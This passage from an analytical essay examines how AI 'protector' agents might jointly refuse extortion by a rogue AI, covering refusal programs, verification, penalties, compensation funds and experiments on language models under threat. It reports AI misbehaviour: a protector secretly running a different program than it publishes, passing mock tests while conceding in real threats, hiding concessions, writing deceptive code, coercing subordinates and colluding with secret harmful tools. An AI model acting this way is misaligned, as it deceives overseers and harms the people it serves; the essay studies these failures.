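| At least one protector concedes | 18.5% | 5% |
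| At least two protectors concede | 1.4% | 5% |
| All four protectors concede | 0.0006% | 5% |

REFUSE(3) is more reliable with copies because it collapses after a single failure, while REFUSE(2) collapses only after two, so it is more reliable with independent designs. A threatener that obtains the model could search for a flaw in private and then use it against every copy, which would make the 5% figure too optimistic. Independent protectors that run the same short refusal program would avoid some of this danger, though a flaw in that program would still affect them all.

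### Checking which program is running

All these agreements assume that a protector will decide using the program it shows to others. The hospital protector could instead publish REFUSE(2) and secretly run something else. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect.

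Testing a protector with mock threats helps only if it can't tell them from real ones. Otherwise it could refuse in every test and still give in when the humans it protects are in real danger. A secure chip could offer better evidence by signing a digital fingerprint of the software loaded on a machine. Other protectors that trust the chip's maker could compare this fingerprint with that of the program they inspected.

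Even then, they would have to know that only this machine can make concessions, because the hospital's owners might have a second system that can also hand over computing capacity.

Separating the refusal rule from the neural network could make verification easier. A small program could control all transfers of computing capacity and block any that the agreement forbids. Other protectors would have to verify only this program, which is much simpler than predicting a whole AI system. But something still has to distinguish concessions from ordinary trade, and that may require the neural network.

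### Commitments that clash

Readable commitments can also make conflicts worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, both may commit before discovering that their demands are incompatible.

The fifth AI system could bind itself to cut the hospitals' power after any refusal, just as the hospital protector binds itself to refuse. If neither sees the other's commitment in time, the fifth system cuts the power and neither side gets what it wanted. Each might have acted differently if it had known about the other's commitment.

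Protectors could make the same mistake with one another. Under REFUSE(2), the others keep refusing if one protector concedes, and that protector's wards do best. If the shipping company's protector and the subscribers' protector both lock in a policy of conceding, each expecting to be the only exception, the other two also concede and everyone gets −4.

The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that AI systems could always solve this problem by making commitments that lapse when they clash. An AI system might expect others to exploit its willingness to back down, and therefore prefer a commitment it can't revoke. The center also treats a decision to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment, so protectors that follow that theory may face the same timing problem.

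Even protectors with plenty of time may have to choose among several stable agreements. Tennenholtz's theorem allows any outcome in which each of the four groups gets at least −4. Universal refusal and universal concession both qualify. So does an arrangement in which only the coastal state's protector may concede, which gives its citizens +5 and the other groups −3. Every protector would prefer to be the one allowed to concede.

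Duclaux and colleagues similarly found fully cooperative, partly cooperative and fully uncooperative equilibria among eight fully transparent programs. Every population of these programs they simulated ended up cooperating fully. This is encouraging, but a population can go through many combinations over time, whereas four protectors might have only one chance before the first serious threat.

Heitzig's *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* offers another reason for optimism. It describes a scheme in which players bind themselves to contribute to a shared good by an amount that depends on what others contribute. If each player learns in a simple way, the group can reach outcomes that no subgroup could improve on by acting together. But learning takes practice, so protectors would need to rehearse with simulated threats or make their commitments in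 stages.

The owners of the four protectors could also talk to one another. Oesterheld pointed out in Filan's interview that one player can sometimes show another the program it intends to submit and ask it to submit the same one. If the owners publish a common refusal program before any threat arrives, the protectors don't have to guess which agreement the others have in mind.

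## Monitoring, penalties and compensation in a refusal agreement

If the four protectors cannot fully read one another's programs, each needs some other reason to believe that the rest will refuse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a country with powerful AI could reassure others, points to unsolved technical problems in proving that an AI system has a promised property. Until someone solves them, the protectors would have to watch one another for concessions, and either penalize those that concede or compensate those that refuse.

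### What counts as a concession

A contributor to the online discussion *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* observes that most of the difficulty in following the advice "don't respond to blackmail" lies in telling blackmail from trade. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong traces many disputes over which is which to disagreement about the baseline, which he calls the default. For example, if managers want to cut pay, the union may say that decent pay is the default because it is long-standing company policy. The managers may reply that the default is a profitable company, and that their industry is in decline.

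Negotiators also try to shift the default by blaming someone else, for instance by saying they may not be able to control their own army. The fifth AI system could likewise say that it doesn't want to hurt patients, but that some of its copies will cut the power unless it gets extra computing capacity to give them.

Armstrong thinks having a settled default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can plan around a default they know. The protectors could therefore write one down before any threat arrives. Each could register its contracts and planned transfers. The agreement could then treat any unregistered transfer to a known threatener as a concession unless the protector shows otherwise. Recording plans in advance would have helped the Finnish doctor whose medical decisions sometimes looked like surrender to patients' relatives, since a treatment plan recorded before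 the relatives complained can't be a concession to them.

A fixed rule will sometimes treat a fair bargain as a threat. If a former threatener becomes the only supplier of a drug, a protector that follows the rule may let the people it protects die rather than appear to give in. The owners could allow exceptions on appeal, but threateners would then try to present their demands as sales.

### Finding hidden concessions

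Transfers of money and computing capacity leave traces, so each protector could route them through a meter that the others can read. A change of policy is harder to detect. If the hospital protector secretly agreed to stop reporting the fifth system's break-ins, the others would see only that reports had become rarer. A threat that ends without an attack might also indicate a secret deal, but it might have been a bluff.

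Indirect signs like these produce many false alarms. Suppose that five in every 100 large transfers are disguised concessions, and that an audit flags 80% of those and 10% of honest transfers. It will flag four concessions and nine or ten honest transfers, so about 70% of the flagged transfers will be honest. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate but a poor reason to impose a penalty. A threatener could also forge evidence, for example by announcing that the hospital protector had paid when it had not. The other three might then punish a protector that had kept its word.

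### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty just above 5 deters a selfish hospital protector only if the penalty is certain and the threatener keeps its original terms. The original demand takes 2 from the hospital, so if the threatener reduces it to almost nothing, the gain rises from 5 to about 7. A believable promise of immunity, as in paid riding, adds another 3.

| Threatener's terms | Gain from conceding | Penalty must exceed, if others find every concession | Penalty must exceed, if they find half |
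| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original demand | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Token demand | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Original demand and a promise of immunity | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Token demand and a promise of immunity | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The threatener could also pay the protector to concede, so no fixed penalty can always prevent a concession. A penalty still makes this strategy more expensive. If the penalty is 12 and certain to be imposed, a threatener that makes a token demand without promising immunity has to add a payment of more than 5.

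False accusations weaken a penalty because refusers risk it too. If the others find half of all concessions but wrongly penalize one refuser in ten, conceding raises the chance of a penalty by only 40 percentage points. The penalty must then exceed 17.5, instead of 14, to outweigh a gain of 7. Large penalties also discourage honest trade. With a penalty of 17.5 and a one-in-ten chance that the others mistake a purchase for a concession, a protector would give up any purchase worth less than 1.75 to its wards.

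Hiding a concession does further harm, because the other protectors can prepare for new threats only if they know about it. A smaller penalty for protectors that confess could help. If the full penalty is 16 and the chance of discovery is even, a protector that hides a concession loses 8 on average. Reducing the penalty to 7.5 for those that confess would make confessing the better choice, and the penalty would still exceed the 7 that a protector could gain by conceding to a token demand.

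### Who does the punishing

Suppose that the penalty is 6, and that each of the other three protectors imposes a third of it by ending some cooperation with the hospital. Each loses 0.5 by doing so. Beforehand, each would gladly promise to accept that loss to prevent a concession that would harm its own wards by 3. Once the hospital protector has conceded, the penalty cannot undo that harm, and a protector that quietly keeps cooperating avoids the loss of 0.5. If one does so, the penalty falls to 4 and no longer outweighs the gain of 5.

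*Second-order free-riding* means leaving others to punish those who break an agreement or compensate those who keep it. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) explains that it arises because a system of incentives is itself a public good. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, cooperators who don't punish do better than those who do and gradually displace them, after which ordinary free-riders can return. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) adds that punishment will probably fail when it costs more than the fines it imposes, even if everyone pays a fair share of that cost.

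Monitoring has the same weakness, since each protector would like the others to pay for the audits. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) models a group whose members help only those with a good reputation, where finding out who has one is expensive. Members who did not pay for these assessments undermined cooperation. The remedy was to check first who had paid and refuse help to those who had not. The protectors could similarly limit rescue services to members that had paid for monitoring.

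Experiments suggest that punishment often makes people cooperate more without leaving them better off. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues had 7,100 people play games in which each could contribute to a shared fund. They tested 360 versions, which differed in features such as group size, the cost of punishing and whether players could talk. In the first wave, the option to punish raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered an index of the group's earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second wave, which repeated each of its versions several times, the index fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68.

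The effects behind these averages varied widely. In the second wave, punishment cut the index by 44% in one setting and raised it by 29% in another. The best predictor of punishment's effect was whether players could communicate. The games involved money and had no threatener, so they are better evidence that the details matter than of how a penalty for conceding would work.

Punishment can also be misdirected. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) cites experiments with 16 groups of participants in which players commonly punished contributors, in some groups so much that punishment no longer helped cooperation. When free-riders could retaliate, cooperators became less willing to punish them and cooperation broke down. A penalized hospital protector might retaliate by making more deals with the threatener.

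Protectors outside the agreement are another difficulty. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) models a population whose members can contribute to a shared good, contribute and also punish free-riders, free-ride, or stay out. Members tend to copy whatever earns more. In one setting, when outsiders had no effect on the shared good, contributors who punish made up the whole population about 86% of the time. This fell to 13% when each outsider destroyed an amount equal to one member's contribution before it was multiplied to produce the shared good, and most of the time everyone stayed out.

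A protector that sells a threatener a safe haven is an outsider of this harmful kind. Designers choose a protector's policy deliberately, so the policy may not spread by imitation as it does in the model. But designers too might see little point in spending resources to enforce an agreement that outsiders keep undermining.

### When a penalty is itself a threat

The threatened penalty, "refuse, or we will make you worse off," sounds much like what the fifth AI system told the hospital protector, so a protector built to ignore threats might ignore the penalty too.

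Armstrong's default point helps here. In his account, a threat is extortion if the target does worse by giving in than under the default, and also does worse than the default if the threatener carries out the threat. Take a penalty of 6:

- If the default is that the other three refuse whatever the hospital protector does, conceding would give its patients +5. The penalty leaves them with 0 if it refuses and −1 if it concedes. By this standard the other protectors are extorting it.
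- If the default is that no agreement exists, all four protectors concede and each group gets −4. Refusing under the agreement gives the patients 0, so the penalty is part of a bargain that benefits them.

The second description fits a protector whose owners accepted the penalty when they joined, but the first fits one that never joined. This is a reason to penalize only members, though members could still decline to help outsiders.

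Consent to a penalty doesn't determine who suffers from it. If the other protectors take generators from the hospital network, the penalty falls on patients whom the fifth system has already endangered. The protectors could instead withdraw shared benefits that have little to do with safety, such as joint purchasing discounts or a vote on new members. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong distinguishes threatening to hurt someone from threatening to end a deal with them. Ending a deal leaves the threatened party no worse off than if the deal had never existed. But the protectors that withdraw also lose their own benefits from the deal.

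Each protector's owners could deposit money with a neutral holder, which would keep it if their protector gave in to a threat. Nobody else would then have to bear a loss to punish that protector. The holder should not divide the money among the other protectors, because they would then profit from false accusations. It could spend the money on emergency care for everyone's wards. The agreement would also have to prevent owners from recovering a lost deposit by spending less on their own wards' safety.

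A more speculative answer is to use surrogate goals, which Oesterheld and colleagues propose as a way to redirect threats. Designers could make a protector care about a stock of otherwise useless tokens as much as about its wards, so that destroying tokens would deter it without hurting anyone. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that a surrogate goal must be credible, so the original difficulty of showing others what an AI system wants remains. It would also be alarming to entrust patients to a system that might sacrifice them for tokens.

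### Paying the refuser

The other protectors could pay the hospital network to refuse instead of penalizing it for conceding. Refusing harms the hospital's patients by 5 and spares the other three groups a total of 9, so any transfer between 5 and 9 leaves all four groups better off than a concession would. If each of the other protectors pays 2, the hospital network receives 6, and every group is better off by 1.

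The threatener can narrow this range by making a token demand. The refuser then gives up 7, so only transfers between 7 and 9 work. If the threatener also pays the hospital protector more than 2, no transfer can make everyone better off. If the threatener instead keeps the original demand and promises immunity, the other groups have more harm to avoid, so the range moves to between 8 and 12 but doesn't narrow.

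Second-order free-riding reappears when the protectors have to pay compensation. Each of the three would pay up to 3, so any two can raise the 5 without the third, and each may hope to be the one that doesn't pay. If two hold back, the remaining protector won't cover the 5 alone. All three are also tempted to break their promise to pay after the hospital protector has refused the threat, so they would have to pay into a fund beforehand. The fund would be least useful if the threatener attacked all four groups at once, because every member would then need help.

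The common fund against blackmail, from the comments on Armstrong's *Blackmail, continued*, is one version of this idea. Another commenter suggested that the whole group reward whichever agent would lose least by refusing, even if that agent would not refuse on principle. This commenter expected less money to be available as the share of committed refusers fell.

Rewarding the system whose refusal would do the least harm to its wards works best when the threatener has threatened everyone but can attack only once. If the shipping company can bring its crews ashore, the other systems could reward its protector for refusing first and drawing the attack onto empty ships. The reward helps less when the threatener chooses one target, because the threatener can choose wards who are hard to move.

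### What the fund can pay for

The other protectors can remove the temptation to concede, without using payments or penalties, by helping during the threat. If they can move half of the ventilator patients to safe hospitals tonight, a concession saves 5 instead of 10, and its value to the hospital protector falls to 5 − 2 − 3 = 0. Giving technical help to keep the fifth system out of the power controls would have a similar effect.

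After an attack, the fund can treat survivors, support families and repair equipment. A payment of 6 may restore the hospital network's total if it saves other patients later, but it does nothing for those who died. This calculation treats a gain to one ward as offsetting a loss to another, which many people would reject when the loss is a life. A stronger justification is that everyone accepts the same rule before knowing who will be threatened, provided the wards themselves have a say.

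Insurance can also weaken precautions. Suppose a successful attack on the hospitals does harm of 10, and a backup generator that costs 1.5 would prevent one such attack in five. The generator saves an average of 2 per attack, so it is worth buying. If the fund covers 6 of every 10 lost, the hospital network bears only 4. The generator then saves the network only 0.8, so the network no longer has reason to buy one. A flat payment of 6 for each refusal avoids this, because the network still bears the full 10 from a successful attack. But it also rewards staged threats, since a protector could arrange an empty threat, refuse it and collect 6.

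Six American airlines tried a fund of this kind against strikes in 1958. According to Time's *Aviation United Front*, they agreed to run extra flights for the passengers of any member grounded by a strike, and to give that airline the extra earnings after expenses. *Labor Policy and the Airlines' Mutual Aid Pact*, a 1975 law journal article, recounts that members later added direct payments. These covered 25% of the airline's normal operating expenses for the flights stopped by the strike. After 1969, they covered 50% in the early stages of a strike.

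Some airlines then made money while on strike. National Airlines operated no flights for four months and still had a net income of $810,000. Northwest earned $17.9 million before taxes during a five-month strike in which it ran 29% of its operations. According to Time, strikes had shut Northwest down about one day in ten since 1960. United, the largest contributor, estimated that without the pact its working capital at the end of 1970 would have been $47.2 million instead of $17.5 million.

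The federal board that regulated airlines thought the pact would not seriously affect their willingness to prolong strikes, and a court upheld its decision in 1974. But the law journal article argued that the payments encouraged airlines to resist an early settlement. *The Demise of Airline Strike Insurance* (Unterberger and Koziara, 1980) reviewed the pact's whole history and concluded that it seemed to have brought higher costs and benefits and "longer strikes, but little else." The Airline Deregulation Act ended the pact in 1978. For strikes that disrupt international flights, U.S. law (*49 USC 42111*) now limits such payments to 60% of an airline's direct operating expenses and to eight weeks.

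The airline pact is an imperfect comparison, because strikers are not extortionists and a patient can't recover from a night without power as an airline can from a lost month. It still suggests that compensation makes members hold out longer, which is the purpose of a refusal fund. It gives little reason to expect fewer confrontations, so the protectors should plan for the fund to pay out repeatedly.

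### Whether to punish or shield a conceder

If the hospital protector concedes anyway, the other three may disagree about how to treat it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) found a similar disagreement among strategies that were all meant to support cooperation.

In an ordinary dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. In Glass's version, each player's strategy is a short text that everyone can see. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and works out whether the first player's strategy would share the money equally or take it all. Glass set the sum at 60 and assumed that each extra unit is worth less than the last. Sharing then lowers the deciding player's utility by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about 3.43, so the gain from receiving a share once offsets the loss from sharing five times.

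Nine strategies each played as dictator against all nine, including a copy of themselves, which gave 81 decisions.

| Strategy | Rule | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Take from selfish strategies and from those that share with them | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat the other as the other would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
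| Conditional cooperator | Share with those that reward cooperation and withhold from non-cooperators | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with those that seem kind or cooperative | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the other would share with one another | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Share if the other's choices depend in a complex way on whom it meets | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
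| Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both share with copies of themselves and take from Selfish, but they treat Generous differently. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous subsidizes exploiters. Chivalry therefore takes from Cooperation coalition, which takes from Chivalry in turn, each punishing the other for its rule about a third player.

Glass then modeled what happens when successful strategies become more common. With strong selection, the population settled into one of two stable mixtures. In one, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each made up a third of the population, and Generous almost vanished. In the other, Chivalry kept Generous at about 17%, and Cooperation coalition almost vanished. About 80% of 2,000 random starting points led to the first mixture. Total welfare differed by only 0.3% between the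 two mixtures.

In a refusal agreement, the threatener resembles Selfish and a conceder resembles Generous. Suppose the hospital protector concedes. The coastal state's protector follows Cooperation coalition's rule and stops helping the hospitals. The shipping company's protector follows Chivalry's rule, treats this as an attack on a victim, and stops helping the coastal state. Two protectors that have never conceded are now punishing each other, which benefits the threatener.

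Research on reputation describes the same choice. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes a rule called standing, under which someone who withholds help from a wrongdoer keeps a good reputation. *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* considers adding a more generous rule, under which those who help a wrongdoer also keep theirs. The generous rule would stop the protectors from punishing one another over the hospital. It would not prevent second-order free-riding, because a protector could avoid the burden of punishing by continuing to help the wrongdoer.

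Punishing conceders is easier to justify than punishing Generous. Generous mainly harms others by making selfishness more profitable, whereas the hospital protector's concession leaves each of the other groups worse off by 3. But the hospital protector acted under duress, and its patients had no say in the decision. An agreement could therefore protect every member's wards, including a conceder's, while fining the conceder's owners. It could also direct Chivalry's retaliation at the threatener, which is the one exploiting the hospital.

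Glass suggests that graded punishments would greatly reduce the losses from such conflicts, because his players could only share everything equally or take it all. The protectors' fine must still outweigh the gain from conceding. They can reduce that gain by moving patients out of danger, and if they can move half in time, even a small fine is enough to outweigh the gain from conceding to the original demand.

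The protectors would also have to agree on who counts as a conceder. When Glass had two other language models judge the same 81 pairings, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decision in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. All the disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counted as subsidizing exploiters. That kind of question would decide whether the hospital's owners pay a fine.

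## How language models behave in shared dilemmas and under threat

Nobody has built a protector yet, but the obvious basis for one would be a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and most AI agents. Researchers have put groups of language models into games where each model can gain by free-riding, and have tested how individual models respond to threats.

### Free-riding

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of one model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so when all seven copies shared one pool, each got back 0.23 tokens for every token it put in.

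In every round, the copies also chose between two groups, each with its own pool. One group had no sanctions. In the other, a member could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share giving 5 or less | Share choosing the group with sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
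| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The o1 and o3 models, which are reasoning models that reason at length before answering, all contributed less than the other four models. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, so reasoning did not simply reduce cooperation. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its highest setting come from one run each.

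Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people in the experiment that inspired this one gave about five punishments for every three rewards. If protectors behaved like the models, they might be more willing to compensate those that refuse threats than to penalize those that concede.

Newer models free-ride in games played only once, whether or not they reason. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played a prisoner's dilemma and three other games with a similar conflict between individual and joint gain. When they played only once, all the recent models nearly always defected. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but it free-rode in about 80% of its decisions in a three-player public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues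 speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced.

The two experiments also gave different instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models no goal, whereas Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximize its own points. Repetition also matters. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 10 of 12 combinations of newer models and prompts were biased toward cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A protector that has orders to put its own wards first and faces one grave threat is in a situation closer to the one-off games in which models defected.

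### Cooperation out of habit

Some models cooperate even when their group would do better if they didn't. In the game used in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each and can give 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept. Reaching 120 is worthwhile for the group only if the chance of catastrophe is above one half.

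Of the five models tested (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B), four gave roughly an equal share of the target at every level of risk above zero. Four also gave when there was no risk and giving was a pure loss. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff, but they kept contributing the same amount. The prompt encouraged this with a statement that the group "must" reach the target and a hint at an equal split. Under a different prompt, which stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, most models gave less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and its share at high risk.

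A fixed habit could be useful in a protector, since a refusal policy is supposed to hold in every situation. But the habit might depend on a few words in the prompt, and a protector's owners would have reason to change those words to favor the people it protects.

### Arrangements that restore cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players:

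- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation:** players meet new partners each round and see their past choices. In one version, they also see how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediator:** players can let a published program choose for them, and its choice depends on who else has done so.
- **Contract:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

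The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the table, 0% is what a player earns when everyone defects and 100% is what it earns when everyone cooperates. A model can score above 100% by gaining at others' expense, or below 0% if others exploit it.

| Model | None | Repetition | Reputation, short record | Reputation, long record | Mediator | Contract |
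| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 62% | 38% | 27% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 9% | 63% | 28% | 15% | 87% | 106% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13% | 65% | 20% | 9% | 85% | 114% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 59% | 33% | 28% | 76% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | −13% | 50% | 34% | 26% | 24% | 45% |
| Qwen3-30B | 9% | 54% | 40% | 32% | 58% | 78% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% | 70% | 80% |

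Contracts worked best on average, although Claude was sometimes too generous under them. Mediators worked well for the stronger models, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to hand over their decisions to the mediator. In a simulated population where higher-scoring models became more common, repetition, mediators and contracts all brought earnings to at least 99% of the cooperative level.

A mediator could run a rule like REFUSE(2) on the protectors' behalf, and a contract could provide for compensation or penalties. The game's software always enforced the outcome, but the hospital protector might secretly concede after handing its decision to a mediator, or fail to pay what it owed under a contract.

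Reputation's poor results are a reason not to rely on published records of refusals. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, and more information about the past made them cooperate less. A rule such as standing, which excuses those who withhold help from wrongdoers, needs this kind of longer record.

### Cooperation between similar models

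Protectors built from the same model might cooperate because they expect to choose alike. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a single prisoner's dilemma, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change occurring by 60–80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every level.

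This is evidence that some models act on correlated decisions in practice. But cooperation became much harder to achieve with more than two players, and there are four protectors here. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so a free-rider might get the other protectors to refuse threats by exaggerating its similarity to them.

### One uncooperative member

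In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) studied four agents that shared a resource, such as a fish stock, for up to 12 rounds. The agents discussed how much to take, and then each took some. In some runs, the researchers made one agent uncooperative. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote that agent's plan in advance and revised it after each round. The plans covered greed, deception, threats, punishment, taking resources first and panic buying.

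| Model | Average rounds survived, all cooperative | Average rounds survived, one uncooperative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the paper's cooperative runs, only the two GPT models kept the resource going for all 12 rounds every time. The Mistral 7B groups failed immediately, even without an uncooperative agent. The abstract nevertheless describes cooperative groups as perfectly stable, in contrast to groups that collapse within one to seven rounds after an agent turns uncooperative.

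The threatening agent announced that it would take 25 units every round, or everything if anyone opposed it. In the cooperative GPT groups, each agent took an average of 10, so the other three would have had to cut their shares to 5 each to keep the total the same. Giving in might have saved the resource in this game, but a protector that gives in makes later threats more likely. The collapses show how much damage one member can do, but not how readily the others gave in to its threats.

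The game in Huynh and colleagues is closer to shared refusal because success depends on a minimum total effort. In groups that mixed different models, one agent that stopped giving in the last round often made the group miss its target. Stopping could be a bad choice even for a selfish agent. Suppose the group is exactly on course to meet its target, the chance of catastrophe if it misses is 90%, and the other five agents make their final contributions. An agent that makes its own final contribution of 2 units keeps 20. If it holds them back, the group misses the target and the agent has a 10% chance of keeping 22 units, which is worth 2.2 on average.

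Groups that had given more than necessary could absorb such a shortfall. A refusal agreement could have a similar margin if it needs fewer refusers than it has members, as REFUSE(2) does.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated what happens when agents copy whichever model earns more. When six agents all played in one group, the model that gave least tended to win. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, a model that gave exactly its share did best when the risk was moderate or high. If there were only four protectors, and their owners copied the one that had lost the fewest wards, all four might likewise end up as free-riders.

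### Reading another agent's strategy

Program equilibrium depends on agents being able to predict what another program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled almost every name in the code. Models were less accurate on strategies that used randomness.

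An accuracy of 88% is too low for protectors. If the errors are independent, a protector that checks three others would judge all three correctly only 68% of the time. Newer models would probably do better than o4-mini, and a short refusal program that all the protectors share should be easier to read than 239 different strategies.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play two games. Each agent saw its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. The researchers told some agents to maximize their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive whenever it helped. The deceptive agents wrote misleading code but did not earn much more than their opponents.

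In simulated competition, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over the population in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Payoff maximizers won in a more complex coin-collecting game. Readable code therefore did not guarantee cooperation, even between two players who could see everything.

### Responses to threats

Before testing surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues needed to know how models respond to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios, such as one in which a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each responded to every scenario 20 times. The rate at which the models gave in is weak evidence of their natural tendencies, because the prompt told them when to give in. The researchers had expanded the prompt because some models seemed never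 to give in during early trials.

In those trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas unless someone suspends a campaign. An AI with this weakness would make concessions even to threateners that could not hurt the humans it protects.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in more realistic situations. In most of its experiments, one agent tries to get a second agent to approve something that a written policy gives the second agent reason to reject. Telling the first agent to use threats raised approvals by about 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception. When the second agent rejected a request after a threat, it mentioned the coercion 80% of the time, and in 77% of cases it stated that the coercion had no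 bearing on its decision. It did so even when refusing put a named person at risk.

Threats worked much better when two agents were scheduling a meeting for their users. An agent told to use threats got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly. Another 44.7% of the runs with threats ended without a meeting, mostly when the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6. In these runs, the threatened agent tended to offer a compromise, which the threatening agent rejected. A strict refusal policy might count even that offer as a concession.

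The reviewing agents may have resisted better because they had a written policy to apply, while the scheduling agents had only their users' preferences. If so, protectors should also have a written rule. But the tasks differed in other ways. For example, approving a bad request is a more obvious mistake than accepting an inconvenient meeting.

When the reviewers approved a request after a threat, they never gave the threat as a reason. The arguments that came with the threat may have convinced them, or may have given them an excuse for backing down. A protector's explanations would therefore be poor evidence of whether it had given in to a threat. Deception had the largest effect, so a threatener might do best to disguise its demand as a trade.

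Models also differ in how willing they are to make threats. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes a test in which an AI manager has a subordinate that will not comply. Anthropic's models did not make threats, while all the models from other developers did. The manager's role also made models more likely to notice that they were being tested.

### Concessions that affect others

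Only a few experiments come close to testing how one agent's concession affects others. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, used language models to simulate American pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland. The other NATO members face a second-order problem, because they must decide whether to enforce the alliance's rules against its strongest member. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9% of the games that Adl and Williams counted as clean, and only three of the eight models ever achieved this. This is evidence that a target backed by allies can hold out, but it does not show whether a Danish concession would have led to demands on other countries.

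Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, tested something closer to free-riding in return for a private benefit. They offered agents secret tools that gave them an advantage and described the tools as unfair and harmful to others. The agents still used the tools to collude when it helped them. The subscribers' protector might likewise accept a private promise of immunity, even if it knew that the people the other protectors guard would suffer. However, the offer in these games did not come from a threatener.

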